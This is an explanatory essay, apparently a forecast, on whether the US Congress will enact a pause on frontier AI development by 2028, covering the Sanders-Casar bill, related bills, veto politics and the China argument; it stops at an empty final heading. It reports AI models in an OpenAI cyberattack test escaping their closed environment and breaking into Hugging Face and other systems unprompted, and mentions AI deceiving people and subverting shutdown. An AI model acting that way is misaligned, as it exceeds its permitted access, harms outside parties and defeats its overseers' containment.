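# How likely the United States Congress is to enact a pause on frontier AI development by 2028

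## How a pause on AI development came before Congress

A pause on frontier AI development is a binding rule that stops companies from training or further developing the most capable AI models for a set time or until a stated condition is met. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent who sits with the Democrats, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced bills in the two chambers of the United States Congress that would impose such a pause until a new federal department has written safety rules. Both bills are in committee, and neither chamber has voted on them. The idea of a pause began in 2023 as a request to AI companies, and it took its present form in Congress after a series of events in the summer and autumn of 2026.

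### Frontier models and computing power

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Two years ago the public knew AI mainly as a tool for helping with research and generating images. Current frontier models solve complicated, multi-step problems and write their developers' internal code, as the Associated Press reported in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). Many work as agents, pursuing tasks by themselves with tools such as a web browser or a programming environment.

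A model of this kind is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, used in a fixed pattern of arithmetic that turns an input into an output. The parameters start out random. The developer runs trillions of fragments of text and computer code through the model, which predicts each next fragment. Software compares the predictions with the real fragments and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error. In later stages, the developer gives the model tasks whose results can be scored, such as mathematics problems or programming jobs, and adjusts the parameters to make successful behavior more likely.

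The total number of arithmetic operations used to make all those adjustments is called the training compute. Laws and bills often use it to identify frontier models. The Casar bill would generally cover any system whose training took at least 10^25 operations, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. A chip that sustains 400 trillion operations a second would need about 800 years to perform that many, and 10,000 such chips working together would need about a month.

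A compute threshold is attractive because a developer can calculate how much compute a training run will use before it begins, when there is no model to test yet. More compute has also tended to produce more capable models, and runs of this size are too expensive for most universities and small firms. But compute is a rough measure, and a threshold goes out of date as researchers find ways to get the same ability from fewer operations. The bill would have the head of the new department adjust the threshold every year.

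### How a bill becomes law

A member of Congress introduces a bill in their own chamber, which refers it to a committee. The Sanders bill, S. 5493, went to the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, and the Casar bill, H.R. 10538, went to the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform. A committee can hold hearings, amend a bill and send it to the full chamber. It can also take no action, which is how most bills fail.

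In the House of Representatives, the majority party's leaders largely decide which bills come to the floor, and a simple majority passes them. The Senate also passes bills by simple majority, but senators can block that vote by extending debate, which is called a filibuster. Ending the debate requires a vote called cloture, which needs the support of 60 of the 100 senators. The two chambers must pass identical text before the bill goes to the president.

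The president can sign the bill or veto it. If he does neither within ten days, not counting Sundays, the bill becomes law without his signature. The exception is when Congress has adjourned and so prevented the bill's return, in which case the bill dies. Congress can override a veto if two thirds of those voting in each chamber agree. Members can also attach a measure, as a rider, to a larger bill that Congress has to pass each year, such as the defense bill. The measure then does not need a separate vote on final passage.

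Unfinished bills lapse when a Congress ends. The 119th Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Unless the Sanders and Casar bills pass in the next few weeks, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in the 120th Congress, which sits until January 3, 2029.

### From the open letter to the Hugging Face breach

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter in March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released its model GPT-4. The signatories, who included Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, four months later. The leading laboratories continued training, and no government imposed a moratorium.

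In October 2025 the same institute organized a second appeal, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that exceeds human cognitive ability across most fields. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that superintelligence could be developed safely and strong public support for developing it. The first appeal had asked for a six-month pause on the next generation of models, while this one had no fixed end date and covered a kind of system that did not yet exist. Its signatories spanned a wide political range, including Steve Bannon, a former adviser in Trump's White House, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser.

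On March 25, 2026, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, announced a moratorium bill aimed at data centers, the warehouses of computers on which AI companies train and run their models. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sanders's office, presented the bill as a pause in AI development to protect human safety.

Most of the later proposals cite an incident that OpenAI (2026) disclosed on July 21, 2026, in which its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a large public repository of AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing how well two models, one of them unreleased, could carry out cyberattacks. The test took place in a closed environment with limited internet access, and nobody had told the models to attack Hugging Face. According to DW, the models used a lot of computing power to find a way out to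 the open internet, then broke into Hugging Face to try to achieve the test's goal.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's cooperation and said the incident might be the first of its kind, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a technical report that OpenAI released on August 26 showed that the company had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and escaping their test environments. The agents had also got into other outside systems. Within weeks of the first disclosure, Anthropic and Meta acknowledged that their own AI tools had carried out hacks.

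Two bipartisan bills followed on July 23. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their systems. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which deals mainly with audits. Neither bill would stop all frontier development. In the same month, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed an open letter that came closer to the idea of a slowdown. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to deliberately pace automated AI development, CBS News reported in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*.

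### September 2026

On September 3, Sanders and Casar announced a plan for a permanent ban on superintelligence and a temporary pause on advanced AI. Axios, in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence. It also noted that OpenAI had released its newest model, Astra, on the day of the announcement.

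Five days later Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic who had earlier worked at OpenAI, resigned and publicly explained that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing toward self-improving superintelligence. Jain's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'out of control' AI fears* quotes Coxon's claim that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (the work of making AI systems reliably do what people intend), did not resign but largely agreed with Coxon about the danger. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years at more than 10% and wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

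On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay calling for the industry to slow down. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build more capable AI systems with little human involvement, which he said had drastically sped up progress since about the summer. The second was the Hugging Face breach. It had hurt nobody and done little economic damage, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet's infrastructure. He argued that the pause proposed in 2023 had made little sense because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers.

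Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside each frontier company, that companies in democratic countries then coordinate on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments seek a global arrangement. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei said that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", which distinguishes his proposal from what Sanders and Casar want. OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Musk all agreed with the essay. WLRN reported in *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* that the Republican speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, warned against rushing legislation on September 13, and that the next day President Donald Trump dismissed the calls for a slowdown.

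Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the Senate on September 23, and Casar introduced the House version on September 24, with Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona among the original sponsors. Some current employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed it. The Senate bill came a day after Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that he rejected international regulation of AI, and shortly before Chinese President Xi Jinping was due to visit the White House. Hours after Sanders and Casar presented the bill, Altman and Amodei told the UN Security Council that their companies were prepared to slow down if safety required it, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026).

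The White House gave its own response on September 29, a day after OpenAI said it was holding back a new version of Astra that fell short of the company's safety standards. Trump met technology executives and signed a one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" with Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. The companies agreed to monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check that those controls work, bring in an independent auditor, and set up a board committee to receive the findings.

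The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", but *'Robust Internal Control'* (NDTV Profit, 2026) points out that it has no penalties or means of enforcement, and that it leaves open who picks the auditors and what standards they apply. It contains no commitment to slow down. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the signatories acknowledged it might make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

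### The midterms and the offices from January 2027

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on November 3, 2026. By December 1 they had at least 259 seats in the House to the Republicans' 173, and 56 in the Senate to 44, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). AI was an issue in the campaign but probably didn't decide it. More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice, but Reuters, in *Democrats flex congressional majorities as Trump accepts electoral losses*, attributed the result mainly to anger over the war with Iran and the cost of living. In his first remarks after the election, Trump said, "I have the power of the veto."

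Supporters of a pause have treated the result as an opportunity. Ansari wants a pause and a superintelligence ban at the top of the Democratic agenda from the first day of the new Congress. In the first week of December, a new group called Irreplaceable started a seven-figure campaign for a halt to all frontier development, modeled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. More than two dozen House members from both parties have joined an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which has the broader aim of writing and advancing AI bills.

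Hakeem Jeffries of New York is set to become speaker of the House in January, and Johnson has said he will not stay on as leader of the House Republicans. In the Senate, Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer of New York as their leader on December 1, which puts him in line to replace the Republican John Thune as majority leader. Congress has not settled which committees will handle AI. In October, Jeffries declined to rule out a special House panel, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their jurisdictions. Schumer has not said whether he supports a joint committee of both chambers. JD Vance remains vice president and can break ties in the Senate. Trump's term runs until January 20, 2029, seventeen days after the 120th Congress ends.

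## What would count as a pause enacted by 2028

The chance that Congress enacts a pause depends heavily on what "pause" and "by 2028" mean. A law that lets an official shut down a dangerous model is a far smaller step than one that stops frontier training across the industry, but either could appear in headlines as a pause.

### The deadline

"By 2028" can mean before January 1, 2028, or before the end of that year. Counting from early December 2026, Congress has almost thirteen months under the first reading and almost twenty-five under the second.

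The extra year makes a limited difference. Trump is president throughout, so on either reading a pause would need him to accept it or Congress to override his veto. The winner of the November 2028 election takes office after the deadline. The membership of Congress also stays the same after January 3, 2027, apart from vacancies and special elections. The extra year gives committees more time to work and allows more time for another incident like the Hugging Face breach. It also includes a presidential campaign and the weeks after the election, when departing members no longer face voters.

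The end of 2028 is the better deadline for a forecast because it includes all but the last few days of the 120th Congress. Any law enacted by the end of 2027 would also meet this deadline, so the probability for the end of 2027 can't be higher and is almost certainly lower. Under the ten-day rule, a bill that reached Trump after December 19, 2028 could become law without his signature in January 2029, too late to count.

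### Four tests

A law counts as a pause on frontier AI if it passes all of these tests:

1. Congress enacted it. Passage by one chamber is not enough, and neither is a resolution that only states an opinion. A rider counts, and so does a veto override.
2. It binds private developers.
3. It stops the training or further development of frontier models, and not only their release.
4. It takes effect without a further decision by an official.

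A pause must bind private developers to count, so the voluntary White House accord does not qualify. A spending rider that barred federal agencies from buying or funding frontier models would not qualify either, because companies could keep developing them with their own money.

The distinction between development and release matters because some of the danger arises before release. A law that only controlled releases would not have prevented the Hugging Face breach, which began in an internal test. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), a bill by Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, defines "deploy" as releasing a system outside the developer's custody. A ban on deployment in that sense would still let a company train a model and use it in its own research.

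The last test separates a pause from a power to halt development, since a law granting that power could be in force throughout 2028 without stopping any training run. Two bills would grant such a power. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", as WLRN reported. The emergency clause of the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) works similarly. Before issuing an order, a cabinet secretary would have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence and make a determination about a "covered incident". These officials serve under a president who, according to WLRN, has called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax".

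A law with a delayed start would pass the test if the statute itself set the date on which all covered training must stop, because nobody would have to decide anything further. It would not pass if training had to stop only once the president certified that China had agreed to do the same.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The Sanders and Casar bills combine a temporary pause with a permanent ban and a licensing system. Congress could enact any of these without the others.

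**What the pause covers.** The House bill's threshold is 10^25 operations, a tenth of Hawley's, which is 10^26 according to Congress Docket, a site that summarizes legislation. A cluster of 10,000 chips that reaches the House bill's threshold in a month would need about ten months to reach Hawley's. The lower threshold therefore covers more models and companies. The power to adjust the threshold every year would also give the department's secretary, whom the president would nominate, some influence over the pause's scope if it lasts beyond a year.

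During the pause, companies could not train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy an unreleased one, The Standard reported. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, usually on a narrower set of examples. The pause proposed in the 2023 open letter was narrower, since laboratories could have kept improving their existing models.

Released models could stay on the market, but a company could not retrain one to correct a fault, even a dangerous one, unless the rule made an exception for repairs. Companies could keep developing smaller systems. Casar stressed that the bill would not pause all AI and spoke of the technology's potential for medical breakthroughs, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

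The pause would have no end date. According to The Standard, it would last until the new department was fully staffed and had established the required safety rules. The sponsors' one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar), says the pause would last until a regulator is "up and running" with clear rules and a process for reviewing models.

It is hard to predict how long this would take. The Senate would have to confirm a secretary, Congress would have to fund the department, and federal rules normally go through public comment, so a year seems optimistic. The condition also gives an administration that opposes the pause an incentive to staff the department fast and write undemanding rules. That would be its quickest way to end the pause, since an empty department would keep the pause in force.

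After the pause, development could resume under a licensing system. Roll Call reported that companies would submit plans to the department before developing a covered model and obtain its final approval before releasing the model to the public. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* adds that companies would need authorization to develop such models at all, and that the department could order a dangerous system disconnected from the internet, modified or disabled. If Congress enacted only the licensing system, it would not count as a pause, because the regulator could approve everyone who applied.

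Under the Sanders-Casar bill, nobody could ever develop or deploy artificial superintelligence, even after the pause ended. The definition of superintelligence changed between the announcement on September 3 and the bill's introduction three weeks later. The early summary covered any system that could "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. The press release for the introduced bill, which appears in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers systems that exceed human performance across most domains. Both versions also cover AI capable of disempowering humanity.

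The new wording is considerably narrower because it covers only models that exceed people across most domains. Frontier models already match people at many tasks, so a prosecutor could have argued under the early wording that the ban covered models already in use.

The bill also bans systems with what it calls "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which may cover more systems than its definition of superintelligence does. According to Roll Call, these characteristics include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Read literally, a ban on models that can deceive people could cover much of what the leading companies sell. Whether it did would depend on how much deception, and what kind, the department's rules and the courts considered enough to trigger the ban.

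A cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, with a board of scientific advisers, would monitor frontier systems throughout their life. It would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands, and the destruction of any superintelligence. It would also work with the State Department toward international agreements, but the domestic pause would not wait for them. Casar acknowledged to reporters that some people, including some in the tech industry, objected to this.

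Company decision-makers and unaffiliated individuals who recklessly broke certain provisions could face fines and up to 20 years in prison, and The Standard reports that others could be banned from the AI industry for ten years. The sponsors compare the prison term to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. They also propose a "corporate death penalty", under which, according to Tom's Guide, a company could lose its authorization to operate and forfeit intellectual property and assets connected with a violation.

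The bill passes all four tests. Its sponsors describe the pause as immediate, it applies to private companies under threat of prison, and it stops training. It would still count as a pause if Congress raised the threshold to 10^26, replaced prison with fines and limited the halt to six months. A law that kept the department and the licensing system but dropped the halt would not count, even if it had the same title and Sanders voted for it.

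### Cases near the line

The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which Sanders introduced in March, would regulate buildings and equipment, but it is the easiest bill to mistake for a pause on AI development, partly because his office presented it as one. Its findings cite the 2023 open letter and warnings from AI executives about catastrophe. Its operative text would bar anyone from starting or continuing to build or upgrade an AI data center. That term covers any site used to develop or run AI models at scale. It also covers sites with a capacity above 20 megawatts that have either liquid-cooled hardware or racks that can each draw at least 20 kilowatts.

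The moratorium would end only after Congress passed further laws, one of which expressly lifted it. Those laws would have to provide for federal approval of AI products before release, protect workers from displacement, and share the industry's wealth with the public. They would also set conditions for future data centers, such as no increase in consumers' electricity bills and a local right to refuse them. The commerce secretary would have to prohibit exports of computing hardware for AI data centers or large-scale AI work to countries without comparable laws, which would probably be most of the world.

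This bill is stricter than the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in one respect, since no regulator could end the moratorium. It is also binding and automatic. But companies could keep training in all existing data centers, with no limit on the size of a run. The ban on upgrades would matter more as chips aged and rivals abroad bought newer ones. The bill would restrict the supply of computing power, so it does not count as a pause on frontier AI.

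A ban on superintelligence alone is harder to classify. If it covered only systems that exceed people across most domains, companies could keep training and selling stronger models until one met that definition, so they would not have to stop any work on the day of enactment. Hawley's bill has an even stricter definition, which Congress Docket summarizes as AI that can operate autonomously over long periods, outperform humans across domains and potentially modify itself to circumvent human control. A ban using either definition should not count, but one using the "match or exceed" wording might if its text clearly required companies to stop training the frontier models of the day.

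The distinction also matters politically because people can support one part of the bill and reject the other. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus responded to the September 3 announcement in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Marcus, 2026). He saw arguments for and against a pause and thought a temporary one, perhaps lasting years, might be necessary, but he opposed the bill because of its permanent, unilateral ban. A senator could take the opposite position and support a ban on superintelligence, which doesn't exist today, but oppose a pause on current AI development.

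Congress might instead limit recursive self-improvement. Casar told reporters that his bill targets this process, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. A ban on AI systems designing and training their successors without human involvement would not count as a pause, because human researchers could still plan and start training runs. It could still slow the companies a great deal, because AI already writes much of their internal code. A ban on any use of AI in building frontier models would be a pause in effect, and so would count, if no company could practically train one without AI. A forecaster would have to judge such a law by its text.

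A mandatory wait of 60 to 90 days between models would count as a pause only if companies had to stop all frontier training during the wait. The pause would be short and would reach different companies at different times, but it would be a binding halt to development for a set period. A law that only made a company hold a finished model for 90 days before release would not count, because work on the next model could continue. The law would need careful drafting, because a company that trains several models at once could otherwise comply by pausing one project while the others ran.

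Developers would almost certainly sue over a pause, and a judge might block it before it stopped any training runs. An injunction would not repeal the law, so it would still count as enacted. It would also count if the administration declined to enforce it. The probability that Congress enacts a pause is therefore higher than the probability that such a law stops frontier training by the same date. The second probability matters more to someone deciding whether to invest in a data center.

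### Halts that do not come from Congress

A voluntary halt would not count as a pause enacted by Congress, even if every frontier company stopped on the same day. OpenAI held back a version of Astra in September, but that decision concerned one release, and the company remained free to keep training and to change its mind. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, Meta and OpenAI each said in 2025 that they would halt development if a system outran their ability to operate it safely, and Anthropic made a similar commitment in 2023. Sanders complained that none of them had taken meaningful steps to act on these promises. A voluntary halt could also make Congress less likely to enact a pause, by removing the reason for one.

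An executive order would not count either, because it directs federal agencies and binds private companies only where an existing law gives the president power over them. A later president can also revoke it with a signature. Trump's orders so far point away from a halt. In June 2026 he signed one that created a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before release, according to The Standard.

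On the day of the White House accord, Trump issued another order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026). A week earlier, he had told his administration to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" because he thought "artificial" made it sound fake, Common Dreams reported. In White House usage since then, the phrase can refer to any AI, so the order's title may mislead anyone searching government documents for a policy on superintelligence.

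A court order halting frontier AI development would not count, because Congress would not have enacted it. Public Citizen and other nonprofits asked for such an order on November 12, 2026, when they sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, according to Claims Journal. They want the court to block further development of the most advanced models under California's laws against unfair business practices. Such an order could stop more training than many of the bills in Congress would, but it would rest on a judge's reading of existing state law, and a higher court could lift it without a vote in Congress.

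## The case that no pause will pass

The case against a pause becoming law depends mainly on who can block one. Donald Trump opposes a slowdown, and Democrats alone cannot override his veto, so a pause needs either his consent or many Republican votes. People who doubt a pause will pass expect it to get neither. They point out that Republican leaders think a halt would give China the lead, that AI investment now supports the stock market and military planning, and that Congress has failed to pass much weaker rules.

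### Trump and the veto

On September 13, 2026, the day after Amodei published his essay, Trump told reporters that "negative forces" were warning of things that wouldn't happen, according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). He said guardrails were possible, but that "whoever wins AI, wins". The next day he posted that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and that the government already had tremendous criminal and regulatory power over AI companies. That month he also told a technology summit in Los Angeles by phone that being careful "doesn't mean we're going to stop an industry", according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'*.

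Trump did not soften his position after Republicans lost both chambers of Congress. Two days after the election, he declared himself "100% in favor of Super Intelligence", The Daily Beast's *Routed Trump Delivers Bizarre Lecture to ‘Foolish’ Leaders* reported. On November 19, he told foreign leaders at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" and "we won't allow that to happen", Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* reported. That is the closest he has come to promising to veto AI legislation in particular.

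His explicit veto threats are broader and looser. On November 2 he told a podcast that he would "veto everything" if Republicans lost, but predicted that Democrats would come over and make a deal after a month or two (Tom Sanders, *Trump says he'll become ‘Mr. Veto’ if Democrats win midterms*, Newsweek, 2026). After the election he promised to veto "insane" bills and told The New York Times, "We'll probably work something out" (*‘They’ll Send Over Things That Are Insane And I’ll Veto Them’*, Republic World, 2026). These remarks sound more like an opening position in a negotiation than a fixed policy. The conservative commentator Bill O'Reilly said he would be surprised if Trump vetoed AI regulation (*Bill O'Reilly Says Trump Is 'Not Scared' of AI*, IBTimes UK, 2026). But O'Reilly was guessing, and he was talking about regulation in general, so even if he is right, Trump could sign a law on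 audits and still veto a pause.

Trump vetoed ten bills in his first term, and Congress overrode him only once, on the annual defense bill. He vetoed two more in December 2025, and the House sustained both vetoes, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump's 'Mr Veto' Threat Sends Chilling Message*.

Trump's handling of an executive order on AI oversight is better evidence of how he would treat a pause. On May 21 he postponed signing it a few hours before the ceremony because he did not want to "get in the way" of the American lead, according to Binkley (2026), *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI*. The draft asked companies to voluntarily submit models 90 days before release. Musk, Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had reportedly warned him that even this could slow a technology integral to the economy, according to Engadget's *Trump postpones AI oversight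 executive order*. The version he signed on June 2 cut the period to 30 days.

Trump balked at even a voluntary 90-day period and is far from accepting a mandatory halt. He also does not simply follow the industry. By September, Musk had joined Amodei and Altman in backing a slowdown, and Trump still refused. If Trump left office early, he would be succeeded by JD Vance, who has advocated working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

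### Republican leaders and the voluntary alternative

Mike Johnson, the House speaker until January, said on September 13 that there should not be a moratorium because "China will overlap us". Two days later he said AI companies could regulate themselves and did not need the government to tell them to slow down, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

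Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, made the same point more sharply, telling Altman and Amodei to "go ahead" if their unreleased models scared them and to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He also suspected a selfish motive, since a company whose product enabled a very damaging cyberattack would face enormous liability.

Sacks is right that any company can stop its own training. But a company that stops alone falls behind its rivals, and rivals that agree to slow down together may break antitrust law. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) noted that Amodei had asked Washington for an antitrust waiver for this reason. So the companies need the government's permission for a coordinated slowdown, but a waiver would provide it without a pause and would be much easier for Republicans to support.

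Johnson is giving up his leadership post, and John Thune will lose control of the Senate agenda, so their views will matter less in 2027 than they did in September. Their members' views will still matter because a pause needs Republican votes. The Republicans who disagree with Trump about the danger mostly want measures milder than a pause. Senator Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who is retiring, rejected the word "hoax" but wanted regulation to start with the industry, and Josh Hawley pointed to his bill for a federal testing program.

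### Would a pause give China the lead?

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, made the fullest version of the argument on September 3, the day Sanders and Casar announced their plan. Its president, Daniel Castro, said, "China will not stop developing advanced AI simply because the United States does" (ITIF 2026). He argued that the ban would give China a decisive lead in the most important general-purpose technology of the coming decades. In his view, the United States would lose economically and militarily, and the dangers of AI would remain because China would build the same systems.

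Whether the critics are right depends first on the size of the American lead. If the best Chinese models are eight months behind and Chinese developers keep their current speed, a six-month American pause would leave the United States two months ahead, while an 18-month pause would put China ten months ahead. The Sanders-Casar pause would probably last more than a year, so on these assumptions the critics are right about that bill, though not about a short pause.

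Trump's boasts about the American lead count against his conclusion, because the further ahead the United States is, the longer it can stop without losing its lead. The best reply is that a month's lead matters more than it used to. If AI systems are now speeding up the development of their successors, as Amodei says, a rival that kept going for a few extra months could gain much more than it would have in 2023.

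Advocates of a pause can answer that the United States partly controls how fast China progresses, because Chinese companies want American-designed chips. If export controls halved the speed of Chinese progress, an eight-month lead would last through a pause of almost sixteen months. In November the Commerce Department issued a licensing rule meant to keep Chinese companies from using such chips in data centers in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Chinese developers would also have no new American models to learn from during a pause.

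Export controls probably cannot be relied on this heavily. Lau and colleagues describe allegations that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data center company and major Nvidia customer, helped supply restricted chips to China. The scandal over Nvidia's chief executive has produced a bipartisan push for stricter controls, but this probably helps a pause less than it seems to, because members of Congress who worry about China can vote for stricter controls and still leave American companies free to keep training models.

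The argument also assumes that China would use a pause to get ahead. China's leaders have given some signs that they take the danger seriously, but these are weak evidence of whether China would stop. China and the United States both signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023, which warned that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Trump said on November 20 that he and Xi had agreed to "some joint guardrails" on AI, but he gave no specifics, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump says he’ll penalize U.S. companies that build data centers* (2026). Statements like these are easy to make, and both countries kept training larger models after they signed the declaration.

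A promise to stop would be more credible if each side could check on the other. Frontier training needs thousands of specialized chips and a lot of electricity, so inspectors or satellites could find the largest sites. It is harder to tell whether a known data center is training a new model or running an old one. A threshold as low as the House bill's makes checking even harder, because a cluster just big enough to reach it would be much easier to hide than the giant sites that train the strongest models.

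The Sanders-Casar pause would start without any such checks, which is its main weakness against the China argument. A law that halted American development only if China halted too would answer the objection, but it would not count as a pause when enacted, and it would leave the decision to a president who doesn't want a pause.

The deepest disagreement is over whether the winner of the race would control what it had built. "Whoever wins AI, wins" is true only if the winner controls its AI. OpenAI's chief scientist said in September that no laboratory had solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed, Stanciuc reported. If that is still true when someone builds superintelligence, coming first would not protect Americans, because an American system could be as dangerous to them as a Chinese one. People who agree with Castro that many of the worst risks are speculative will see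 a Chinese lead as the larger danger, while those who share Hubinger's fear of extinction will probably worry more about losing control of AI.

The argument can affect votes even if Congress never settles this question. Members who accept that AI is dangerous can cite it as a respectable reason to vote against a halt, and its influence among Republicans is probably the second-biggest obstacle to a pause, behind the veto.

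### The stock market and the military

The Associated Press reported that Trump regards AI as an engine of the American stock market, and recent trading partly supports that view. Global stocks fell to 18-month lows in the week of the election amid fears that a Democratic Congress would slow the AI industry. Trump told Americans that Democrats had caused the drop in their retirement accounts. On November 20, a sell-off in AI shares pulled the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, down 3.7%.

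Neither fall was a reaction to a pause, and the second came during the Nvidia scandal, on the day of Anthropic's stock market debut. But if investors sell at the prospect of ordinary regulation, they would presumably sell much more as a pause approached a floor vote. Members would see those losses before they voted, but they would never see any disaster the pause prevented. The argument could fail if AI shares crashed for some other reason, because Congress would then have less wealth to protect and more angry investors to answer to.

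Castro's second economic point was that more capable AI could speed up medical research, raise productivity and lower costs for families. Under the Sanders-Casar bill, people would keep the benefits of models already on the market but go without the gains from stronger ones during the pause. Those expected gains are much of what investors are paying for.

The military now depends on the same companies. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to deploy their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on AI in national security. In a memorandum of June 5, the president told agencies to make the most advanced frontier models broadly available to national security staff, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A pause would leave these agencies with the models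 that existed when it began. Congress could exempt military work, but the exemption would be hard to police because a company can sell the same model to both the Pentagon and the public.

### Weaker bills that Congress has not passed

Congress seems unlikely to agree on a pause if it cannot agree to require an off switch. In September the Senate blocked the AI Emergency Button Act, a bill by the Louisiana Republican John Kennedy that would have required developers to give humans a way to shut their systems down, according to *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026). Roll Call found that month that no AI safety bill had a critical mass of support. Thune was still negotiating one with the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar and did not know whether it would gain any support. *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) called consensus on federal AI rules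 "almost unimaginable this year", and *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) described significant legislation as unlikely before a major incident.

These judgments were about 2026 and a Republican Congress, which had passed 121 laws by that autumn, the second fewest of any Congress in four decades. They are weaker evidence about 2027 and 2028. Congresses controlled by the president's opponents have also passed major laws, including the welfare reform of 1996. But Bill Clinton chose to sign that bill rather than veto it, and Trump would have to make the same choice about a pause.

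Some of the weaker bills also stalled because members wanted stronger ones. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, opposes a light-touch approach. Some Democrats and safety advocates dislike the FRONTIER Act because it would override state AI laws for three years. So the failure of a mild bill doesn't always mean a stronger one has less support. But Cantwell demanded federal standards and independent testing, which companies could meet while they kept training.

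Republicans have defied Trump on AI before. He wanted a national AI standard in the defense bill, but Congress left it out in December 2025, and Hawley called the provision "terrible", according to TRT World's *Trump signs executive order to curb state AI laws*. Enacting a pause would be much harder, because its supporters would have to pass a bill over Trump's objection, while opponents of the standard only had to keep it out of one.

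### How far the administration has moved

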